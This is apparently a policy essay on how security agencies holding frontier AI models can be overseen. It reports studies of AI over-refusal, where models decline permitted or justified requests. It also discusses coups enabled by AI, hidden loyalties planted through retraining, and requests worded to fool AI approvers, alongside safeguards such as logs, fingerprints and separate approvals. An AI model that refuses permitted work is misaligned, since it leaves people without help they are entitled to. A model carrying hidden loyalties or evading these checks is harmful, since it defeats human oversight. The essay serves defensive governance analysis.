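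Current models may also be less useful to people who resist an unjust government than to the government itself. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) asked models to help users get round rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In most cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule but generally still declined to help. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* asked ten models for material criticising governments and their leaders. They refused 34% of the requests about places with restricted freedom and 14% of those about freer ones. An official who controls a model's weights can remove such refusals, which a dissident using a commercial service cannot do.

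It is also unclear how much a model ought to refuse. Hall gives the example of an official who asks for help to "optimize citizen engagement scoring", which could be ordinary administration or part of a system of repression. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest officials and would raise the democratic objection to a company veto. Hall proposes making models better at recognising what they are helping to build, and letting democratic rules and contracts determine when they should act on it. That seems right for ambiguous work, but it does not help when the people who write the rules abuse them.

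Officials could use the threat of an AI-enabled coup to justify centralising control of AI, which makes such a coup easier. An agency can argue, for example, that it should take custody of model weights and supervise training because company executives might plant secret loyalties in the models. Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" instead recommends sharing capabilities among companies, auditors and different branches of government, and centralising only if other risks make it necessary.

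Sharing also makes theft more likely, so Davidson and his co-authors would limit who gets the most dangerous capabilities, while spreading access widely enough that no small group has them alone. How widely to share depends on the capability. Wide access to a model that can analyse laws and budgets adds little danger and helps a legislature keep up with the executive, but it may be too risky to share a model that can disable power grids as widely. An agency has a much stronger case for exclusive control of the power-grid model, but that case should not extend to everything else a general model can do.

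## Building checks into an agency's custody

An agency that holds a powerful model has to protect it from foreign spies and from its own staff. The safeguards below follow roughly the order in which an agency would build them, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. For example, a log of requests to the model is of little use if someone has a second copy whose requests nobody logs.

### Limit and register the copies

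The agency should first decide how many copies of the weights it needs and where they may be stored. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) calls keeping the weights on a few monitored systems a prerequisite for many other controls. One forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine undoes the security of the rest. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, some AI developers still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

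A register should list where each copy of an AI system is, who authorised it, who can start it and when the agency will delete it. It has to include retrained versions and backups, since Joshua Schulte copied backups at the CIA. The register makes it harder for an insider to take a copy or run one privately.

A register lists only the copies that someone reported, so the agency also has to look for others. It can search its storage for very large files. It can also compare its AI chips' activity with its logs, because a hidden copy needs chips to run. If the chips were busy for 1,000 hours and the logged requests account for 900, someone should find out what the chips were doing for the other 100.

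When an agency keeps few copies, a single power failure stops more of its work, and staff overseas may get slower service. The register of copies has become a formality if searches keep finding unlisted ones and nobody asks how they got there.

### Secure the weights against theft

RAND's report defines five security levels by the strength of the attacker that a system can probably resist. SL1 stops only amateurs. The higher levels matter more to an agency:

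- SL2 consists mainly of good ordinary practice, applied everywhere. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.
- SL3 should stop criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. Staff use the model only through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and the system has two independent layers of defence.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading intelligence services, which can run more than 100 of them a year. The most important protections move from software into hardware, and there are four layers.
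- SL5 should stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Apart from copies in active service, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Nobody gets near them unsupervised, and there are eight layers.

A foreign state would probably make stealing an agency's copy of a frontier model a top priority, so the agency should aim for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach that level, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. An intelligence agency has a head start because it already runs isolated networks, but the CIA's loss of its hacking tools shows how badly staff can run a secret network.

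RAND's security levels are only a rough guide. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Large model weights take a long time to steal if the hardware limits how fast data can leave. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out no more than one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days of continuous transfer to take the whole file, while honest users could still receive more than 150,000 words of text every second. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits, which some thought would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work.

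There was far more agreement about confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators cannot read. Ordinary encryption leaves the weights exposed while a model is running, and confidential computing would reduce that exposure. The technology was not ready for this use in mid-2024.

Strong security also makes staff less productive. Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered so low a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Securing the weights does not protect everything of value. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can pass on the know-how behind a model in a brief conversation.

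A list of measures does not ensure that anyone carries them out. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American schemes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. To succeed, a scheme needed a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, firms complied less and left more gaps.

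Their strictest proposal for AI developers includes inspections, government attempts to break in, and the power to suspend a company's operations. It would provide the most security but impose the heaviest burden, while voluntary schemes would be less burdensome and less secure. An agency that holds a model's weights needs something close to the strict version, because it has no customers or competitors to punish poor security. If it inspects itself and nobody can suspend its permission to hold the model, nobody independently verifies or enforces its security requirements. Its security rating is a formality if the rating stays the same after testers steal the weights.

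### Vet and monitor staff

Vetting protects against spies, thieves and employees who could be blackmailed. The agency should concentrate its vetting on people, including contractors, who can copy the weights, retrain the model or administer the logs. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) requires a programme for detecting insider threats, and SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity.

Most of the people a screening test flags will be innocent, because few employees are corrupt. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 employees are corrupt, and that a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest staff. It would flag eight corrupt employees and about 50 honest ones. The agency should therefore investigate flagged employees before deciding whether to dismiss them.

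Vetting also slows hiring, and a leader can use it to remove people who might report abuse, so someone outside the unit should review removals. Vetting has become a formality if staff get a clearance once and nobody checks them again, or if nobody reads the records they agreed to release, as happened with Bruce Ivins at Fort Detrick. It is being misused if the people who lose access are mostly those who complained.

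### Require independent approvals

The agency should require a second approval before anyone copies the model's weights, switches off its safeguards, or uses it to investigate a judge or journalist. Forethought suggests such approvals for access to models without safeguards, and adds that a developer could avoid training such models.

The protection from requiring two approvers depends on how independent they are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of staff are corrupt and that whether one approver is corrupt has no bearing on the other. The chance that both are corrupt is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000 pairs.

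Now add a 0.5% chance that one corrupt superior controls both approvers, perhaps because both depend on that person for promotion. The chance that the pair would approve an abuse becomes:

0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0051

This probability is about 0.5%, roughly 50 times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the superior. Adding a third approver under the same superior would barely change it. Adding one from another organisation, with a 1% chance of being corrupt and no tie to the superior, would reduce it to about one in 20,000.

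The system should also choose the approver at random. If each colleague has a 1% chance of being corrupt and a corrupt employee could pick any of 50, the chance that at least one of them is corrupt would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The employee would still have to find that colleague without alerting an honest one.

If an agency uses AI for the second approval, ten copies of one model count as only one check, because they share the same weights and blind spots. A cleverly worded request that fools one copy will probably fool the others. Anyone who retrains the model can change all ten, and a hidden loyalty would be in every copy. Models from different developers are more independent, though they may have learned from similar data, and the same official might write the instructions for all of them.

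The main drawback of review is the staff time it takes. If an agency has 200 sensitive requests a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, it needs about seven full-time reviewers, and some urgent requests will have to wait. Approval has become a formality if reviewers answer within seconds and never say no. Auditors can test for this by secretly submitting improper requests and counting how many are approved.

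Reviewers also need to know that they can safely refuse. The Follow the Rules Act of 2017 bars agencies from punishing federal workers for refusing an order that would break the law, but few employees know about such protections, according to *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* (Gotbaum and O'Keefe, 2026). The act is part of a personnel law that excludes the CIA, the NSA and the FBI, so staff there have to rely on other protections.

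### Keep logs that users cannot alter

Logs help catch authorized users who misuse the model through the questions they ask. A useful log records who made a request, what they asked, what data the model opened, how it answered and who gave approval. Such records matter more as AI replaces staff. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) note in *Law-Following AI* that an AI accomplice could have an erasable memory, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

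Schulte was able to delete logs at the CIA because he had the necessary access. RAND's SL4 protects logs in hardware, and an agency can add a check based on digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from a file of any size, and changing anything in the file produces a different string. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on.

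An insider who controlled the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. The system should therefore send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every few minutes. This lets that body detect later changes to past entries without learning what the agency is doing. The fingerprint cannot reveal a request that was never logged, so logging has to happen at a gateway that every request passes through.

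The outside body also needs staff with security clearances who can read the log entries without asking the agency each time. The agency will object that this exposes its secrets to more people, and a complete log would be valuable to a foreign spy, but the risk is worth taking for a model that could search a whole population's messages. The log has become a formality if outside readers rarely open it or if officials define some uses as exempt, as the FBI in effect did with its search filters.

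### Separate those who hold, use and audit the model

If one unit stores the weights, uses the model and reviews the logs, its members can work together to hide an abuse. The agency should give these jobs to separate groups. The people who store the weights should have no access to intelligence databases, and the people who use the model should be unable to copy or change it. The auditors should have read-only access to everything.

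Forethought recommends dividing the stages of model development among different human teams, even once AI could do all the work. Each extra team costs money and slows repairs.

The division will not stop a director who oversees all the teams. At the NSA, the auditors, and preferably the holders too, should answer to someone outside the agency. The usual sign that the separation is weakening is a temporary exemption that never expires, such as an administrator who keeps access to both the model and its logs after an emergency repair.

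### Verify that the model is the one that was tested

An official might replace a tested model with one that has fewer safeguards or a hidden loyalty. Forethought suggests taking a fingerprint of the weights immediately after training, storing it in several safe places and regularly checking the model against it. The agency should also repeat the check whenever it loads the model. If even one of the model's billions of numbers has changed, the fingerprint will not match.

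A matching fingerprint shows that the weights have not changed since someone first recorded them, but it does not show that they were safe then. It also does not cover the rest of the system. Someone could change the standing instructions, remove a filter or connect the model to a new database without changing the weights. RAND therefore recommends frequently comparing the whole system with an approved configuration.

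Technical staff often retrain models for legitimate reasons, and each new version needs a new fingerprint and another round of tests, which can delay an urgent fix. The check is only a formality if the person who changed the model can also register the new fingerprint, or if new versions go into service before anyone has tested them.

### Train the model to refuse illegal orders

The safeguards so far restrict the people around the model, but O'Keefe and colleagues propose restricting the model itself. Their law-following AI would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that benefits its user. A henchman may still obey many laws to avoid attention, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit.

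O'Keefe and colleagues care most that the model obeys the constitution, the central parts of criminal law and the basic rules against injuring others, and they do not insist that it obey every law. They think the case for law-following is strongest in government, where they would require an AI agent to pass a test of it before taking on a sensitive role.

In one scenario, a president who is losing a re-election race in 2032 secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate the rival candidate. Agents built simply to obey would carry out the order, since they have no conscience and no fear of prison, but agents built to follow the law would refuse.

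Another scenario shows why lawsuits are not enough. A prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same, there might be nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person and the state may be immune. More than 40 scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

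### Who would interpret the law

Murder is an easy case. The official who wants files on protesters, and has a secret legal opinion allowing it, is a harder one. The model's answer depends on whose interpretation of the law it follows:

- If the model relies on its own interpretation, it might reach an eccentric conclusion and apply it throughout the government.
- If it predicts what a court would decide, it relies on an institution that already settles such disputes. But some rules that bind the executive almost never reach a court. The model would also have to ignore improper ways of winning, such as bribing a judge.
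- If it accepts the executive's interpretation, a compliant lawyer can unlock almost anything, much as a White House oversight lawyer did in the Iran-Contra affair. The president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require models that sometimes reject those interpretations.

Judges could rule directly on what the models must do, but then a single district judge might change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

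Predicting how the courts would rule seems the best starting point for a model used by a security agency. If no court has ruled on the issue and the request concerns people inside the country, a secret legal opinion should not be enough to justify it. The model should pass the request to a lawyer outside the agency and not act on it until that lawyer answers.

### Objections about error, urgency and command

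Models have become much better at legal reasoning. Lawfare's workshop report notes that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022. But a model in an agency, unlike one taking an exam, often gets the facts from the person making the request, who may be lying.

The model will also refuse some lawful requests. If staff make 500,000 requests a day and the model wrongly refuses one in 1,000, it will block 500 lawful requests daily. Someone has to hear the appeals, and frustrated staff will look for a less careful model. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a model should sometimes be able to act when the law is uncertain, but they do not settle how much legal risk it may take.

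An AI system that wrongly refuses an order in combat can get people killed. The workshop report gives the example of an autonomous weapon that endangers allies who depend on it by failing to attack a lawful target. The laws of war are hard to apply mechanically because they require commanders to weigh harm to civilians against military advantage, and no formula can settle that comparison. An agency could let a named officer override a refusal in an urgent military operation, provided that the override is immediately reported to the outside body that reads the logs. If overrides became routine, the safeguard would be a formality. There is less reason to allow them for searches of citizens' messages, which can usually wait for a lawyer.

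Officials may also object that a machine has no right to disobey an elected government. NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to use AI they can control, and a commander could argue that a model that refuses orders is not under control. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that democratically enacted laws are a more legitimate limit than a developer's own moral views. Human subordinates already have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, so a law-following model would preserve an existing limit on command. This reply is strong when the law is clear, but when it is unclear, the model should refer the dispute to people with legal authority to settle it.

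O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection to testing may be that it would slow the government's adoption of AI. An agency could reduce the delay by starting with the models that can search private data, break into networks or control weapons, and by using simpler checks for a model that only translates documents.

Some workshop participants worried that giving an AI legal duties would draw attention away from the people who built it. In an agency, the official who gave an illegal order should remain responsible whether or not the model refused. Each refusal should also be reported automatically to the outside body, so that the official cannot quietly try again with another model.

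Because retraining can remove these refusals too, law-following AI depends on the fingerprint checks and on keeping users away from the weights.

### When the abuser is in charge

These safeguards are much weaker against an agency's director. In the two-person example, the chance that one superior controls both approvers rises from 0.5% to near certainty if the abuser heads the agency and both approvers work there. The director may also be able to grant exemptions, transfer auditors and approve a retrained model. An approver, key holder or log reader outside the agency can still stop or expose the director, unless they all answer to a head of government who supports the abuse.

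A president can go further by replacing the people who interpret the law. Lawfare recounts that in February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the senior military lawyers of the Army and Air Force, claiming that they would be "roadblocks". The United States carried out at least 35 strikes that year on boats it accused of smuggling drugs, and most expert commentators concluded that the strikes were illegal. A model that deferred to the department's lawyers would have adopted the legal judgement of their replacements.

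Maurer (2025) argues that little besides executive branch institutions and their staff can check a president who does not fear elections, impeachment or prosecution. Replacing those staff with obedient AI would weaken that check too. A model that follows the law might restore some of that check, but only until the president found someone willing to retrain or replace it.

Internal safeguards can still make such an abuse slower and harder to hide. A president who has to dismiss an auditor, replace a key holder and order a new model gives more people a chance to object, and leaves more evidence. Forethought argues that some leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards may be worthwhile even if a determined leader could eventually remove them.

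The agency should therefore place some safeguards where the president alone cannot remove them. A court or legislature could receive the log fingerprints, along with an automatic notice whenever someone dismisses an auditor or suspends a check. It could also hold part of the key that decrypts the stored weights. Withholding that part would not regain control of a copy that is already running, so the court or legislature would need to hold it before the agency first loads the model.

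## Oversight from outside the agency

A court that holds part of a decryption key has to know when to withhold it, and it will usually depend on the agency for that information. Several outside overseers already watch American security agencies, but as far as the published rules show, none has a specific role over the AI models those agencies hold. Each has to reach the models through older and more general powers:

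| Overseer | What it may see | What it can stop | How it could reach an agency's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Most secret activities, if the agency reports them | A programme's funding, through legislation | Budgets, briefings and subpoenas |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | What the government files | Section 702 collection and searches | Rules for models that search intercepted messages |
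| Inspectors general | Almost everything in their own agency | Nothing directly | Audits of logs |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes | Nothing | Reviews of AI used against terrorism |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records, with limits for intelligence | Nothing | Audits that Congress requests |
| Ordinary courts | The evidence in a case | An unlawful act, if someone can sue | Lawsuits |
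| Whistleblowers | Whatever their job shows them | Their own part in the work | Reports to an inspector general or Congress |
| The press | What sources and public records reveal | Nothing | Leaks and records requests |

### The intelligence committees

The law requires agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. That duty arguably covers a decision to take custody of a frontier model, but an agency could treat the decision as an ordinary software purchase and not report it.

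The committees can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and write limits into the yearly intelligence bill, but only for programmes they know about. The newest AI rules do little to inform them. Hickok points out that Executive Order 14409 does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Under NSPM-11, agencies report their waivers to the White House.

Members of the president's party also have less reason to embarrass the president. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Jim Himes, who will chair the House committee, has promised "aggressive" oversight, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*

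### The surveillance court and Section 702

The Chief Justice picks the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court from the ordinary federal courts, so the president cannot dismiss them. Every year they approve or reject the government's rules for Section 702, the law on intercepting foreigners' messages. This review gives the court more direct influence over AI than any other overseer. For example, it could require the government to treat a model's summary of one American's messages as a search for that person. But the court usually hears only the government's side, and it can rule only on practices it knows about.

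In March 2026 the court objected to the agencies' search filters but approved another year of surveillance, according to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff gave the administration until 6 November to explain why it had not published the ruling and to name the officials responsible.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* reports that renewal talks had broken down after Trump chose Bill Pulte, who had no intelligence background, as temporary head of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Collection continues under the court's March approval until 17 March 2027, and a company that refuses to hand over messages risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

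In April the House passed a renewal of Section 702 that would add monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. In June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that some senators now want to attach a renewal to a larger bill. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include one in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

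More than two dozen civil liberties groups oppose that plan because it would avoid a separate vote on requiring a warrant to search for Americans. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *Coalition Says Don't Renew Spying Power in NDAA*, they argue that the question is more urgent because AI makes Americans' data cheaper to analyse. The agencies' supporters reply that the programme works and that compliance has improved. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) cites findings by the privacy board's staff that searches for Americans had helped stop threats to lives and infrastructure.

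The expiry date forced Congress to debate the programme, but the agencies did not have to accept new limits because collection could continue for nine months without a law. The agencies will face much more pressure in March.

### The dismissed inspectors general

An inspector general is the overseer best placed to read an AI system's logs, because inspectors general work inside their agencies and have broad access to records. They report to Congress as well as to the agency's head, but they cannot order anyone to stop an activity. At the CIA, the director can block an inquiry to protect vital security interests, but must give the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days.

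In January 2025, less than a week into his second term, Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that by June 2026 he had fired nearly 20, and his administration had put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates their work. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz, 2026) describes cancelled reports, deleted web pages and mass firings.

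A 2022 law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. Trump gave neither when he fired inspectors general in January 2025. That September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the firings were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general, because the president could give the required notice and fire them again. The law can therefore delay a dismissal and alert Congress, but it gives little protection to an inspector general who finds that the president ordered an abuse.

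### The privacy board and the power to dismiss

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review counterterrorism programmes. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). In January 2025 Trump removed two Democratic members. The chair was already due to leave, so only one Republican remained. The Record reported that without a quorum the board cannot open or close a project, although its staff can continue work the members had already approved. The board could not, for example, begin an inquiry into a new AI programme.

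The two members sued and won in May 2025. That July the D.C. Circuit (2025) let their removal stand while it considered the case. It reasoned that protecting such officials from removal by the president would "sever a key constitutional link" between voters and the president they elected.

The Supreme Court then made the privacy board members' case harder when it held on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the majority left room for protection against such firing only where an agency "exercises no part of the executive power". Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026) reports that in November the board members' lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that Congress had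 shown it wanted the board to be independent, partly by moving it out of the Executive Office of the President.

The members' best argument may be that the board has little power. It can investigate, advise and publish, but it cannot order an agency to do anything, so it arguably exercises no executive power.

If Congress creates a commission inside the executive branch to oversee AI and lets it switch off an agency's model, the president can probably fire the commissioners. Congress might be able to protect them from dismissal if they can only investigate and report. The power to stop an agency is safer with a court, because the president cannot remove its judges.

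### Auditors and ordinary courts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, and the president cannot fire its head. It can audit almost any federal programme, though intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests. Hickok notes that Executive Order 14409 gives the GAO no role in reviewing AI models. Congress can still ask it for an audit. The GAO has studied how the FBI polices its own inquiries, and it could similarly study how an agency logs its use of a model.

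Unlike the auditors, ordinary courts can order an agency to stop. But the person suing has to show that the agency harmed them, which is very hard when the programme is secret. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

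Judges have been more willing to protect agencies' staff. In July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for CIA and other intelligence officers whom the administration had tried to dismiss because of temporary diversity assignments. Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* reports that the officers had no right to keep their jobs, but the agencies had to follow their own rules on reassignment and appeals. In October federal judge Jesse Furman rejected the argument that civil service law unconstitutionally takes power from the president, according to Wagner's *Judge* (2026).

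These rulings only slightly help an employee who refuses an unlawful order. An agency that follows its dismissal rules can still remove a difficult auditor, and it will usually finish the abusive operation long before a court hears the auditor's case.

### The lawsuit over the secret framework

The administration has refused to publish its AI review framework, and a lawsuit is testing how much the courts can make it disclose. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August 2026, and then sued. In September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies join the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement.

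On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information that other statutes protect, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite the September agreement.

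The exemption for deliberations looks weak because it protects advice given before a decision, and officials are already using the framework. The classification claim is stronger if officials classified the text properly, though a judge can read the document privately and order the release of any part that is not secret. In September a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy by saying that officials would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that none of the 60 pages can be released.

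CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of the reviews or say who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it.

### Whistleblowers and the press

An intelligence employee or contractor who discovers a serious abuse can report an "urgent concern" under a 1998 law. The complaint goes to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. An employee whose complaint isn't forwarded can approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency's head and follow the head's instructions on how to do so securely.

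This procedure came close to failing in 2019. An intelligence officer complained about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, and the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after government lawyers advised that the law did not cover it. Congress got the complaint because Atkinson told the committees that it existed. Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

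The law forbids retaliation against intelligence whistleblowers, but they generally cannot sue over it and must rely on inspectors general and the executive branch for a remedy. A report on the misuse of an AI model would therefore go through an office whose head the president can dismiss.

Leaking to a journalist avoids that office. Journalists first reported the court's ruling on search filters and the request to pause encryption research. But the source takes a great risk, because the Espionage Act does not let a defendant argue that a disclosure served the public. Journalists also depend on someone inside the agency knowing what happened, and fewer people will know if a model does the work.

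### What makes AI harder to oversee

Few overseers can test a model. Nobody can tell from reading a model's weights that it favours the president's allies, whereas a committee lawyer can tell from reading a wiretap order that it names the wrong person. The executive branch was also short of people who could test models. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, said in June 2026 that the administration had not hired the experts it needed and described its approvals as "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

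Outsiders also lost an independent source of test results when officials told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued testing for the government.

If an agency's staff make 500,000 requests a day to an AI system, no committee can read all the logs, but an outside team could read a random sample. At a minute per request, six or seven people could read 3,000 a day. If one request in 1,000 is improper, the team would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one improper request on the first day.

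Suppose that an official misuses the model for only five requests a day, all about one journalist. The team has a 3% chance of seeing one of these requests on a given day and about a 59% chance over 30 days. It would also have to recognise the request as improper, which may be hard if the wording is only "summarise this person's recent contacts". Random reading works poorly against a careful campaign aimed at one person, though it works well against widespread abuse, so the team should also read every request that concerns a journalist, judge or politician.

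An AI system could read the entire log, but the overseers would need one that the agency does not control.

Classification adds to the difficulty by hiding both the threshold for restricting a model and the results of the tests.

### Which proposals would help

Unclassified summaries are the easiest reform. De Mooy would require every review to end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named law. Officials would give written reasons, and an inspector general or Congress would have to be told if they failed to report. A summary would show whether officials treat similar companies alike, though it can't prove that the tests were honest.

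Deadlines and appeals protect a developer whose model the government has restricted. De Mooy wants appeals to go to a different authority from the one that made the decision. Under the Atlantic Council proposal, the Commerce Department's testing centre would assess the model, and the department's export bureau could act only on the centre's written finding. These reforms would not protect a citizen whose messages an agency searches with a model it already holds, because there would be no developer to bring an appeal.

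A team of about ten cleared technical staff, working for the congressional intelligence committees or the Government Accountability Office, could rerun an agency's tests, read samples of its logs and question its engineers. Overseers also need models about as good as the agency's, and should get these directly from developers where possible so that the agency cannot supply an altered version. The executive branch would still control the staff's security clearances and could use that control to obstruct their work.

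Legal protection for AI whistleblowers is still mainly at the proposal stage, and the proposals mainly cover companies. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people at AI companies who report security flaws or violations of law. It could cover an engineer who learns that a company has planted a hidden loyalty in a model. An NSA analyst would still have to use the weaker whistleblower procedure for intelligence employees, and that gap matters more for rogue use than the one at companies.

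Expiry dates make officials justify a power again, but the Section 702 lapse shows why the law should be clear about what happens after a power expires. If Congress authorises an agency to hold a model for two years, the law should specify whether the agency must then delete its copies or may keep running them under existing approvals.

Some of these ideas are already in bills. According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 includes transparency rules, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to report serious incidents to Congress. Representative Thomas Massie's Surveillance Accountability Act would require federal law enforcement to have probable cause before accessing Americans' private digital data. Cleared testers for Congress and equal access to models remain mostly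 suggestions from researchers. All these bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them by then.

### What the new Congress could do without the president

The president can veto a new statute, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. But the Congress that takes office in January 2027 could do a good deal by itself:

- Decline to renew Section 702 until the president accepts new limits. After 17 March this would threaten the collection itself, and Himes expects "a very different 702" if Congress renews it next year.
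- Hold hearings, as the Center for American Progress urges, and subpoena the framework and records of how agencies use their models.
- Ask the GAO to audit the agencies' AI, and hire technical staff within the committees' existing budgets.
- Refuse to confirm nominees for security posts until the agencies answer questions.
- Vote to publish classified information. Both chambers have rules that allow this over the president's objection.

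Subpoenas to officials may produce little in time. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute an official who withholds documents on the president's orders, and lawsuits are slow. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021. Congress may do better by questioning the companies. The White House briefed a few of them on the framework, and those companies have weaker grounds than the president's advisers for withholding its unclassified terms from Congress.

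### Britain's judicial commissioners

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who signs a warrant for a security agency to intercept messages or hack a device must normally get a judicial commissioner's approval before the agency can use it. The commissioners, who are serving or retired senior judges, consider whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and give written reasons if they refuse. The minister can then ask the chief commissioner to reconsider, but has no further appeal. In an emergency, the agency can use the warrant immediately, but it ends unless a commissioner approves it within three working days.

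The commissioners' office also inspects the agencies and, unlike the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, has a permanent panel of technical advisers. The prime minister appoints the commissioners on the recommendation of senior judges and others. The prime minister normally cannot remove one without votes in both houses of Parliament, which is far stronger protection than an American inspector general has.

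The commissioners depend on what the agencies tell them. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had for years unlawfully kept some of the data it collected under warrants. MI5 knew about the problem but did not tell the commissioners who were approving its warrants. The commissioners refuse few applications, which could mean that the agencies apply carefully or that the commissioners defer to them.

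British law does not require a commissioner to approve each use of an AI model on data that an agency already has. In 2024 Parliament created a lighter procedure for large datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies wanted to train AI on them. Still, the basic arrangement would suit AI well. The law could require an agency to get a judge's approval before connecting a model to a new collection of private messages. This happens rarely enough for a judge to examine each case. Inspectors could later check that staff had stayed within the approval.

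### The agencies' case for secrecy

Officials have good reasons to keep some information about powerful models secret. A foreign spy could learn from detailed test results which model to steal and what it could do. A company may hesitate to report a dangerous discovery if it expects the report to become public. A congressional office that holds an agency's logs will probably be easier to hack than the NSA.

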